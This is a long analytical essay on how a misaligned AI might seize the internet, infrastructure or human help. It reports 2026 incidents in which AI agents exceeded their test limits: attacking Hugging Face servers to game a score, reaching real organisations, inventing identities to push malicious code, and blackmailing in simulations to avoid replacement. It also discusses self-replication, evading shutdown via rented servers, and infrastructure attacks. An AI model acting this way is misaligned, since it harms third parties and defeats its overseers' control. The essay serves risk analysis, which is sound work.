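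METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the exercise's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

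The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed this only after the intrusion. Such delays would have helped an AI that wanted to keep the computers it had captured.

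Several experts think people have read too much into the incident. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the sandbox's security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the incident negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

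They are right that the intrusion partly reflects how weak the sandbox was. It is less clear that the agents' goal makes the case harmless. People at OpenAI gave the agents the final goal of a good score, but nobody there wanted an attack on another company. The agents chose the attack as a means to that score, which is enough to make their behaviour misaligned. The goal does limit what the case shows about takeover, because an agent that is only trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to stay in Hugging Face's servers afterwards. Amodei answers the charge of negligence by pointing out that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

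### Other agents on the live internet

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases of its own, about one in 47,000, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The testing company Irregular had supplied an environment that should have had no internet connection, and Claude was told in the prompt that it had none, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI then disclosed that the same thing had happened when Irregular tested its models. The low rate is only mildly reassuring, because the models in most of the runs may never have had a route to the internet.

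The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to treating everything as a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic said it still went further than the company would have liked. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but one case per model is too few to show a trend.

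The UK institute, AISI, found a higher rate in a test with fewer restrictions. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July, and in 10 runs, about 8%, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent cases.

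In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* also reports that an agent sent harmful files to real people, and that another left public messages and account details, which agents in later runs found and used. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the attempts failed and caused no real-world harm as far as the institute knows.

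The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse to measure what they could do without them, so none of the agents escaped from anything. The institute isn't sure when, or whether, the agents fully understood that their actions were real. But nobody had told them to deceive people, and the accounts they left behind are the closest any of these incidents came to an AI keeping control. One agent's work was still useful to others after its run had ended, through the accounts it left, although no copy of the AI survived.

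On 28 July, three days after the exercise started, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. As at OpenAI, noticing the agents took longer than stopping them.

### An internet with no central switch

Misra's further objection applies to any attempt to seize the whole internet. He told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet is a network of networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip," he said. A method that captures one kind of machine will fail on others, and the internet's designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

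The variety of machines on the internet is a good reason to doubt that an AI could control all of them. But many different machines can depend on the same supplier. In 2024, one faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices around the world, with no attacker involved. An AI that got into a supplier like that might reach many organisations at once. The same episode also counts against an AI keeping control for long, because people found the fault and restored their systems.

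The internet has no central switch that would let someone seize it, but this can also help an intruder, because there is no switch for clearing an AI out either. A network that keeps working when parts of it fail will also keep the remaining parts of a botnet connected. Owners would have to clean the infected machines separately. A company like Google can do that quickly, but Gulf News notes that schools, hospitals and waterworks can take years to update their software and build defences.

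Researchers have argued for decades about whether cyberattackers or defenders have the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side. For example, attackers can choose when and whom to strike and need only one success, while defenders decide how to lay out their networks, can monitor them and can recover from damage. He concluded that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer about which side it will favour. He also noted that many people consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, and that hacking played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

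Which of those arguments matters most depends on the AI's goal. An AI trying to damage one company needs to succeed only once, so it has the usual attacker's advantage. An AI trying to keep control of a large part of the internet must succeed repeatedly against thousands of separate defenders, any of whom may find a trace of it and warn the others, so most of the advantage shifts to the defenders. If the AI only wants to survive, the advantage shifts back to it, because one server that nobody checks would be enough.

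Some people who doubt an internet takeover still expect serious harm. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an incident doesn't have to affect the whole internet to be a disaster, and that his big worry is an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks a rogue agent might cut off one region's internet by shutting down a power station.

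### Computing power

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks an AI is unlikely to take over the internet anytime soon because so few computers could run it. He told Gulf News that today's leading models "require massive data centers just to run them." Advanced chips are scarce, and governments restrict their export. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks criminals who use AI agents face the same limit.

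The amount of memory a model needs gives a rough test of this objection. A model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers learned in training, and a computer must hold all of them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. A model with one trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB) if each parameter takes up 8 bits, or one byte. Developers can often round the parameters to 4 bits, which halves the requirement to 500 GB but reduces quality somewhat.

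A common type of AI server holds eight specialised chips. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and its successor, the H200, has 141 GB. A home computer might have 16 GB, or 32 GB on an expensive graphics card.

| Machine | Memory | One copy at 8 bits (1,000 GB) | One copy at 4 bits (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB | Two servers | One server, with 140 GB to spare |
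| Server with eight H200 chips | 1,128 GB | One server, with 128 GB to spare | One server, with 628 GB to spare |
| Home computer, 32 GB graphics card | 32 GB | 32 computers | 16 computers |
| Home computer, 16 GB | 16 GB | 63 computers | 32 computers |

The figures for home computers are too generous, because they leave no memory for anything else and ignore the slow connections between houses. A captured home computer could run a much smaller but far less capable model. One with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. To run full copies of itself, an AI would therefore have to get into data centres, or at least into the server rooms of companies and universities with specialised chips. The few organisations that own such machines pay a lot to run them and would probably notice if one stopped doing its work.

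But a single copy needs far less hardware than Thickstun's "massive data centers". Companies need data centres of that size to train models and serve millions of customers, while one copy of this model fits on one or two servers. A server can run many agents at once, because they share the same parameters and each adds only its own working memory. If each agent needed 5 GB, the H200 server running the model at 4 bits would have enough spare memory for about 125. Ten such servers could run a swarm as large as the one in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models. If those have several trillion parameters, the number of servers needed would rise in proportion, but they would still fit in one room.

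Thickstun's argument is also a weaker objection to Amodei's botnet than to Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI workers, because the machines in a botnet don't need to run copies of the AI. Criminals have run botnets for decades on devices that couldn't run any large model. The captured machines pass on traffic, store files or hide where commands come from, while a few computers elsewhere send the commands. An AI could use home computers in the same way. Scarce chips limit how many copies of it could run at once, but not how many machines those copies could control.

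### Self-replication

Thickstun said he would find the fear of an internet takeover more realistic if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. People might then shut it down in one place, and it could reappear in another country where they had no authority.

Some evidence of this kind exists, but it is incomplete and getting old. In 2025 the UK institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover the parts of self-replication: getting money and computers, copying a model's parameters from where they are stored, starting the copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. The models could, for example, rent cloud computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that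 would last. The institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is many generations old. It lacked persistence and the ability to deceive people about its identity, among other abilities, and in July 2026 newer agents invented identities without anyone telling them to. We can't safely assume that current models still fail the same tasks. But an AI that can do each part separately may still fail to do all of them in a row, for the same reason that a 32-step attack is much harder than any one of its steps.

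Copying the parameters would take time and could attract attention. At 10 gigabits per second, which data centres can easily provide, 500 GB takes about seven minutes. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, it takes more than two days. A developer that watches for large transfers out of its network has a fair chance of stopping the faster transfer and an excellent chance of stopping the slower one. An unusual flow of data exposed the agents in the institute's exercise.

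### Pulling the plug

In July 2026, the common objection that someone could just switch the AI off was largely correct. The agents had reached other organisations' systems, but their models still ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled. An agent that escapes this way stops when its model stops. Any programs it had already installed on captured machines could keep running and causing damage, but they couldn't make new plans.

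Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that an AI could avoid being shut down by contacting a company that rents out computing power and moving to hardware that its developer doesn't control. "They can't unplug you," he told Gulf News, because either the AI pays for the service or the people who do pay don't know the AI is there.

Rent would not be a great obstacle. If a chip costs $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year, which a small business could afford. Moving to the server would be harder. A closed model's parameters are among the most valuable things its developer owns, and an AI would have to copy them out unnoticed, get past the rental company's checks and keep paying. Even then, the rental company could shut the server off. Aguirre's argument therefore depends on the AI staying hidden, so that nobody knows which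 server to shut off.

Copies of a misaligned AI are easier to find when the hardware that can run them is scarce. If only a few companies own suitable servers, investigators have few places to check, and the companies can share information about unusual customers. Investigators would have more trouble finding copies in a country that didn't cooperate. Shutting down every data centre would stop the copies, but it would also stop hospitals, banks and many other services from working, so people would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

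Some developers also publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. No single company can switch those models off, and such an AI does not need to steal its own parameters. Any protection that depends on keeping the parameters of the strongest models secure lasts only until a published model becomes as capable as they are.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to these problems in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and he outlined legislation that would include independent testing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which could matter if a copy turned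 up across a border. Evaluators with the same access as employees might have spotted OpenAI's message board months earlier, but they would be of little use against a copy already running on a rented server elsewhere.

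## Harm through infrastructure and financial systems

An AI on a rented server might cut off a town's water by taking over the small computer that controls a pump. Banks and stock exchanges are open to similar interference because they act on electronic instructions. People have attacked both kinds of system for decades. These attacks have caused some physical damage, but people have often repaired the effects quickly. The main dispute is whether AI could cause harm faster than people can undo it.

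### How a command becomes physical damage

An industrial control system works as a loop. Sensors measure conditions such as the pressure in a pipe or the speed of a turbine. A programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer, compares each reading with the value operators have set and signals an actuator to correct any difference. Staff monitor the process and can change the settings from a control room. An intruder who takes over the controller can give the same orders as the staff, including orders that push a machine beyond what it can withstand. The force that breaks the machine comes from the steam, pressure or motion already inside it, so the intruder only has to send a signal.

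Several safeguards can block the signal or limit its effect. Many operators keep the control network separate from the office network, so that an intruder who can read the company's email still can't reach a pump. The separation is rarely perfect, because engineers want to work remotely and managers want live production figures. Mechanical safety devices don't depend on the network. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, regardless of the controller's commands. Safety systems that run on computers offer weaker protection. In 2017, intruders got into one at a Saudi petrochemical plant, although the only known result was a shutdown.

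Staff who notice trouble can often disconnect the controller and work the equipment by hand, if the plant still has manual controls and people who know how to use them. After that, the length of the outage depends largely on the availability of spare parts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that transformers, which power grids need to change voltage, can take years to replace. They also warn that infrastructure operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years or even decades, because some can't stop the plant to install a fix and others rely on software whose maker has gone out of business.

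An attacker also has to know what would break the machine. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that this engineering knowledge is scarcer than access. It describes an intruder who destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, whose engineers then spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The security company Profero blamed a group directed by the Iranian state. A review of industrial attacks in the second quarter of 2026 covered about forty cases, including this one, and only a handful reached any machinery. A program called ZionSiphon targeted Israeli water plants, but a coding mistake made it delete itself, and its developers had never finished the part meant to do the damage.

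AI could weaken this barrier, because language models are trained on far more engineering manuals than most criminals have read. But an attacker also needs details about the particular plant that manuals don't cover, including repairs and changes that nobody wrote down. An AI might find some of these details in the operator's files, though it would be harder to learn what only the staff know.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and CrowdStrike

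Four well-known cases give a sense of scale. The first three were deliberate attacks and the fourth was an accident.

| Event | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Damaged roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukrainian power grid, 23 December 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | Power returned within about six hours |
| Substation near Kyiv, 17 December 2016 | Cut about a fifth of the city's supply | Power returned in a little over an hour |
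| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | Crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | Most worked again within about a week |

Stuxnet is the clearest example of software destroying machinery. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It reached a plant with no direct internet connection and went unrecognised for a long time, but it needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of one set of machines. It slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it.

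In 2015, hackers from a Russian military unit attacked Ukraine's power grid. They interrupted the supply but left the generators and power lines intact, and workers restored power by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. The control systems took months to recover fully. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites the attack as evidence that hackers can destroy critical infrastructure such as power grids, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the attack supports. In a more automated grid with fewer staff, the outage might have lasted longer.

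The 2016 attack had less effect, but researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, later concluded that the attackers had probably meant to cause lasting damage to equipment and had failed. A short blackout is therefore only partly reassuring, since it may be due to an attacker's mistake rather than the strength of the grid.

The faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded flights around the world in 2024 harmed far more organisations than any of the attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes and helped its customers recover, but technicians still had to repair many of the computers one at a time. An AI that had sent out a harmful update on purpose would try to hinder the recovery, and might have prepared a second update.

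### AI and industrial control systems in 2025–2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in attacks on Mexican government bodies, including a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Dragos found that Claude recognised on its own that one of the utility's computers might lead to the water controls, and looked for a way to reach them. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the operating equipment. The models sped up the use of published hacking methods but did not invent new ones for industrial systems.

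Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* adds that the intruder had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. This is probably the most worrying detail, because many criminals who break into a utility's office network would never notice the controls beyond it, and here the AI pointed them out. However, the attack stopped at the barrier between the networks, so it doesn't show whether the AI could have worked out how to damage the plant.

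Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports a more direct test of models' knowledge, in which the cybersecurity company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5–92.9% of attempts. Among models with published parameters, the best foreign one did so in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. But Frenos, which has a commercial interest in the subject, gave the models information about their targets and never tried the plans on real equipment, so plans that looked workable could still fail. It acknowledged that some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

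In August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-written tools against a common family of Siemens industrial controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies calling this "an active threat". They described reconnaissance and preparation, not damage. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* also mentions a July attack on the control equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. Small utilities like these often use the same equipment and have few security staff, so an attacker who learns to break into one may be able to break into many.

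AI systems are getting better at attacking infrastructure. Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems by May, and in October *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research that also suggested improvement. But none of these cases shows an AI, with or without human help, causing serious physical damage to a public utility.

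### Deaths from a long power failure

The most obvious way for an attack on infrastructure to kill many people is to cause a national power failure that lasts for months. No large country has had one in modern times, but Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria is a rough guide. The hurricane struck on 20 September 2017 and knocked out the island's entire grid, and some homes had no electricity for almost a year.

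The Puerto Rican government commissioned a study from George Washington University's Milken Institute School of Public Health. The resulting report, *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, estimated 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658–3,290. Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected without the hurricane. The report put the population at 3,327,917 just before the storm.

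The death rate over those six months was therefore:

2,975 ÷ 3,327,917 ≈ 0.000894, or about 89 deaths per 100,000 people

In a country of 330 million people, roughly the size of the United States, the same rate would give:

0.000894 × 330,000,000 ≈ 295,000 deaths

The study's confidence interval becomes about 264,000–326,000. That range covers only the statistical uncertainty about Puerto Rico. Other researchers have estimated quite different death tolls, partly because they covered different periods and used different methods.

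| Estimate for Puerto Rico | Deaths | Same rate in a country of 330 million |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of monthly death counts, to December 2017 | 1,139 | 113,000 |
| Simple increase on the previous year, to March 2018 | 1,650 | 164,000 |
| George Washington University, to February 2018 | 2,975 | 295,000 |
| Household survey, to December 2017 | 4,645 | 461,000 |

The lowest and highest figures come from Science News' *Officials raise Puerto Rico’s death toll from Hurricane Maria*. The figure of 1,650 comes from *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025), which compared death certificates with those of a year earlier. This method probably underestimates the toll, because Puerto Rico's population fell by about 8% after the storm and a smaller population should have had fewer deaths. The paper also cites a review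 that put the likely toll at 3,000–3,500, close to the university's estimate.

A national blackout could kill fewer than 295,000 people, because the estimate attributes all of the deaths from Maria to the loss of power. Maria also flooded homes, blocked roads and injured people directly. A cyberattack would leave the roads open and most of the power lines standing. A richer country might also cope better. GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying* (2018) reports that death rates returned to normal by November in the island's high-income areas and by December in middle-income areas. In the poorest areas, the risk of death was up to 60% higher than expected over the whole period.

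There are also strong reasons to think the number could be higher. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, and many of its people could leave. A country of 330 million could not evacuate 8% of its population, over 26 million people, and few neighbours could supply it. A nationwide power failure could also stop the factories and fuel deliveries needed for repairs. Deaths might then rise much faster than the population affected. In a cold country, a winter blackout would also expose people to dangerous cold, which Puerto Rico didn't face.

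According to GW Today, about 43% of the excess deaths came in September and October, but there were still 558 excess deaths in January, more than in November or December. Cowan and colleagues found increases in deaths from heart disease, diabetes, sepsis and Alzheimer's disease, and about three-quarters of those who died were 65 or older. This suggests that interrupted care killed many people who would have survived with working clinics and refrigerated medicines. Restoring power to hospitals early could save many such people, even if most homes still had no power.

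A toll of 295,000 would be a national disaster, but it is below the millions that count as mass death. A blackout seven times as deadly would kill about two million. Extinction would require a far higher death rate. About one person in 1,100 died in Puerto Rico, so the rate would have to be more than 1,100 times higher to kill everyone in the country. If every country had an equally deadly blackout, about 7 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people would die. The rate in a global blackout could be many times higher, but some people would still have wells and local food, and some have never had electricity.

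### Automated trading and market crashes

Automated trading can turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Many programs sell when prices drop, to limit losses. Their sales push prices down further, which makes other programs sell. If each fall causes another half as large, a first fall of 1% leads to a total fall of 2% (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each causes another nine-tenths as large, the total is 10%. If each causes another at least as large, prices keep falling until the programs stop or new buyers appear.

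In the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of stock market futures began when investors were already nervous. Other programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and many of the firms that normally bought shares withdrew. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, share values fell by about a trillion dollars in minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in one important market gave buyers time to return, and they regained most of the loss almost as quickly as they had fallen.

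Exchanges now have stronger safeguards. US stock markets normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by 7% in a day, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did with more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash.

These measures work well when the fall has no real cause. They can't restore the value of a company whose factory an AI has wrecked, and they don't protect everyone who traded in the meantime. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The exchanges let most of the trades stand, and the firm needed a rescue. A bank panic could do more lasting harm than a stock-market crash, because people who fear for their savings withdraw them, and even a sound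 bank can run out of cash. Governments can guarantee deposits and lend to banks, but the economy may take years to recover from lost jobs and failed businesses.

### Money that an AI could keep

An AI that wants power might do better to collect money quietly than to crash the markets, since a crash would reduce the value of whatever it owned. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggest that an uncontrolled AI could use similar methods to pay for more copies of itself.

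An AI would have trouble keeping stolen money in a bank account, because banks have to identify their customers and can freeze accounts and reverse many payments. A cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a network of many computers, so payments don't need a bank's approval. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that this creates new kinds of AI harm. In general, nobody can freeze a cryptocurrency account or reverse a payment, and the account doesn't have to carry its owner's name. A smart contract is a program stored on the same network that can pay people automatically when they meet its conditions. Usually even its creator can't change it, so an AI could use one to reassure strangers who wouldn't otherwise trust it to pay them.

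AI agents already hold cryptocurrency, and they often mishandle it. Marino and Juels describe one that meant to send someone a $100 tip and instead sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent into giving away about $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started to earn cryptocurrency on their computers. This case is the closest to misalignment, because nobody had told the agent to seek money.

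These amounts are small for a government but useful to an AI. At the earlier price of about $210,000 a year for a rented server with eight chips, the mistaken tip would have paid for one server for more than two years. A billion dollars would rent about 4,800 such servers for a year, but an order of that size would attract attention.

Digital money also becomes easier to control when someone tries to spend it. Marino and Juels note that governments can regulate the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can sometimes freeze them. Users can avoid some of these controls by choosing companies that enforce them badly. But land, chips and electricity contracts must be bought from someone and usually need a legal owner, and a court can seize them later. Money could help an AI gain power while people still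 respect property and don't know who is paying. It would be much less useful once they knew and started confiscating what the AI had bought.

### War through misattributed attacks

An attack on infrastructure could kill far more people if it started a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could help attackers hide their identity, so the victim might retaliate against an uninvolved country. Soldiers, or automated weapons acting on a false alarm, would then carry out the final physical step. Lohn adds that someone could direct an AI to imitate another group's methods as a false flag.

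Lohn mentions other evidence that investigators can use, including the attacker's likely motive, the ownership of the computers used, and the communications of leaders and commanders. He thinks AI might help to piece it together. If a misaligned AI had carried out the attack, spies monitoring the accused government would find no order for it and perhaps a good deal of confusion. That could clear the government, but only if its rival waited for the evidence. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible, and leaders who believed a larger attack was coming might not wait that long.

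Hendrycks and colleagues say that cyberattacks that damage infrastructure are rare because they count as acts of war and bring a full military response. The known cases don't support this very well, because states have so far responded with more restraint than the argument assumes. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and the attacks on Ukraine's grid took place during a conflict that had already begun. Lohn observes that cyberattacks have a reputation as aggression that goes unpunished.

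That restraint might not last if attacks became much more common. Suppose each serious attack has a 0.1% chance of leading to war. A hundred attacks would then carry a total risk of about 10%. If AI halved the risk of each attack but made attacks ten times as common, the total would rise to about 39%. These invented figures illustrate Lohn's point that more attacks could increase the risk of war even if each one became less likely to cause it.

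Automatic retaliation would be even more dangerous. In a 2014 interview, the whistleblower Edward Snowden said that the National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks. The program might later have been able to retaliate on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a "flash war", in which automated systems answer one another's attacks too quickly for people to intervene, much as trading programs reacted to one another in 2010. They contrast this with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. Unlike a bad trade, which an exchange can cancel, a missile strike cannot be undone. Keeping people in charge of the decision to retaliate, and giving them time to make it, would remove much of this risk.

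A nuclear war would do much more harm than any blackout, though it would be unlikely to kill everyone directly. It would also be hard for an AI to control, and an AI that provoked one to weaken humanity might lose the power stations and data centres it depends on.

### Repair and repeated attack

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI-enhanced attacks could be deadly for the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure. The historical cases suggest much smaller and more temporary effects. Lohn thinks relying on that record would be unwise because it comes from a period of relative peace between the countries with the best hackers. He also notes that some attacks have already been very expensive. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017, caused billions of dollars in losses. Terrorists might want to cause worse damage but have so far lacked the skill, which AI could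 give them. A misaligned AI might have that skill and, unlike a government, might not fear retaliation.

Most recorded attacks were also not sustained. Ukraine's engineers could restore the grid because nobody cut it off again soon afterward. Lohn notes that attackers can quickly rebuild their tools after a defeat and that AI agents would not get discouraged, although each failed attempt could expose them.

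Whether repairs could keep up with attacks depends on how long each repair takes. If an AI disabled ten water or power plants every day and engineers needed a week to restore each one, about 70 would be out of action at any time, which a large country could probably manage. If each repair needed a part that took a year to arrive, the number would reach 3,650. Damage to software that technicians can reinstall is therefore much less dangerous than damage to equipment that factories make slowly and in small numbers. The strongest case for catastrophe is an attack that destroys many large transformers at once, but no known cyberattack has come close to that.

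Operators could respond by disconnecting their plants from outside networks, which would make work slower and more expensive but would stop most new attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends backup power for hospitals, spare capacity in essential systems and regular practice in restarting the grid. These measures work against any cause of failure, including storms, and don't require anyone to know whether the attacker is an AI. Given these options, the effects of a single attack seem more likely to be temporary than catastrophic. Temporary effects seem less likely in a long campaign against a country that has few spare parts and whose operators have forgotten how to run plants by hand.

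The second situation could become more common as operators replace staff with AI. Lohn describes human operators as a barrier between an attacker and the physical effect, and as a help in recovering afterwards. With fewer of them, attacks would be easier to carry out and harder to recover from. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people could come to depend on AI to run the economy and lose the skill to take back control. An AI in that position would not need to break into a power station, because the station's owners would already have given it control.

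An AI that ran the electric grid might gain power without killing anyone, by threatening to stop work. An outside hacker would find such a threat harder to make. Lohn points out that revealing too much about a planned cyberattack allows the victim to prevent it, so the hacker would have to show that the threat was real without explaining the attack. The AI could show that its threat was real by switching off one city for an hour. People could defy it only if they could run the grid without it.

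## People and laboratories acting for an AI

An AI could get people to do physical work for it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them, or by openly asking them to join it. These methods differ in how many people they could reach, how long those people would keep helping, and how likely it is that someone would notice.

| Method | Number of people | Duration | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
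| Paying | As many as the AI can afford, for ordinary work | As long as the money lasts | Low for ordinary jobs, much higher for suspicious ones |
| Persuading | Potentially millions | Probably short without repeated contact | Low for one conversation, high for a large campaign |
| Deceiving | Many, for small tasks | Until someone checks the story | Rises with each request |
| Threatening | Few, because the AI needs a hold over each person | Until the victim seeks help | High |
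| Recruiting openly | Unknown, probably a tiny share of those it asks | Possibly years | Very high, unless it chooses people well |

These are rough judgements. Researchers have measured persuasion carefully, and there are several documented cases of AI agents hiring people or bringing them together. There is much less evidence about threats. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. This shows that models can come up with blackmail, but not that it works on real people.

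### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

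Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
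| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching probably helped a little, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

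The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were bad at noticing false ones. An AI with no regard for the truth could therefore still be persuasive.

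The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could change what people did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 5–10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

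A short-lived effect could be enough for an AI that wanted to influence one vote or decision, but it would be a poor basis for a conspiracy lasting months. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study, and most strangers won't spend 14 minutes talking to an unknown correspondent. But each participant had only a few conversations, and nobody has tested whether daily conversations over a year would make the effects last or grow.

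### Attachment to GPT-4o

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some become attached to one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or about 27%.

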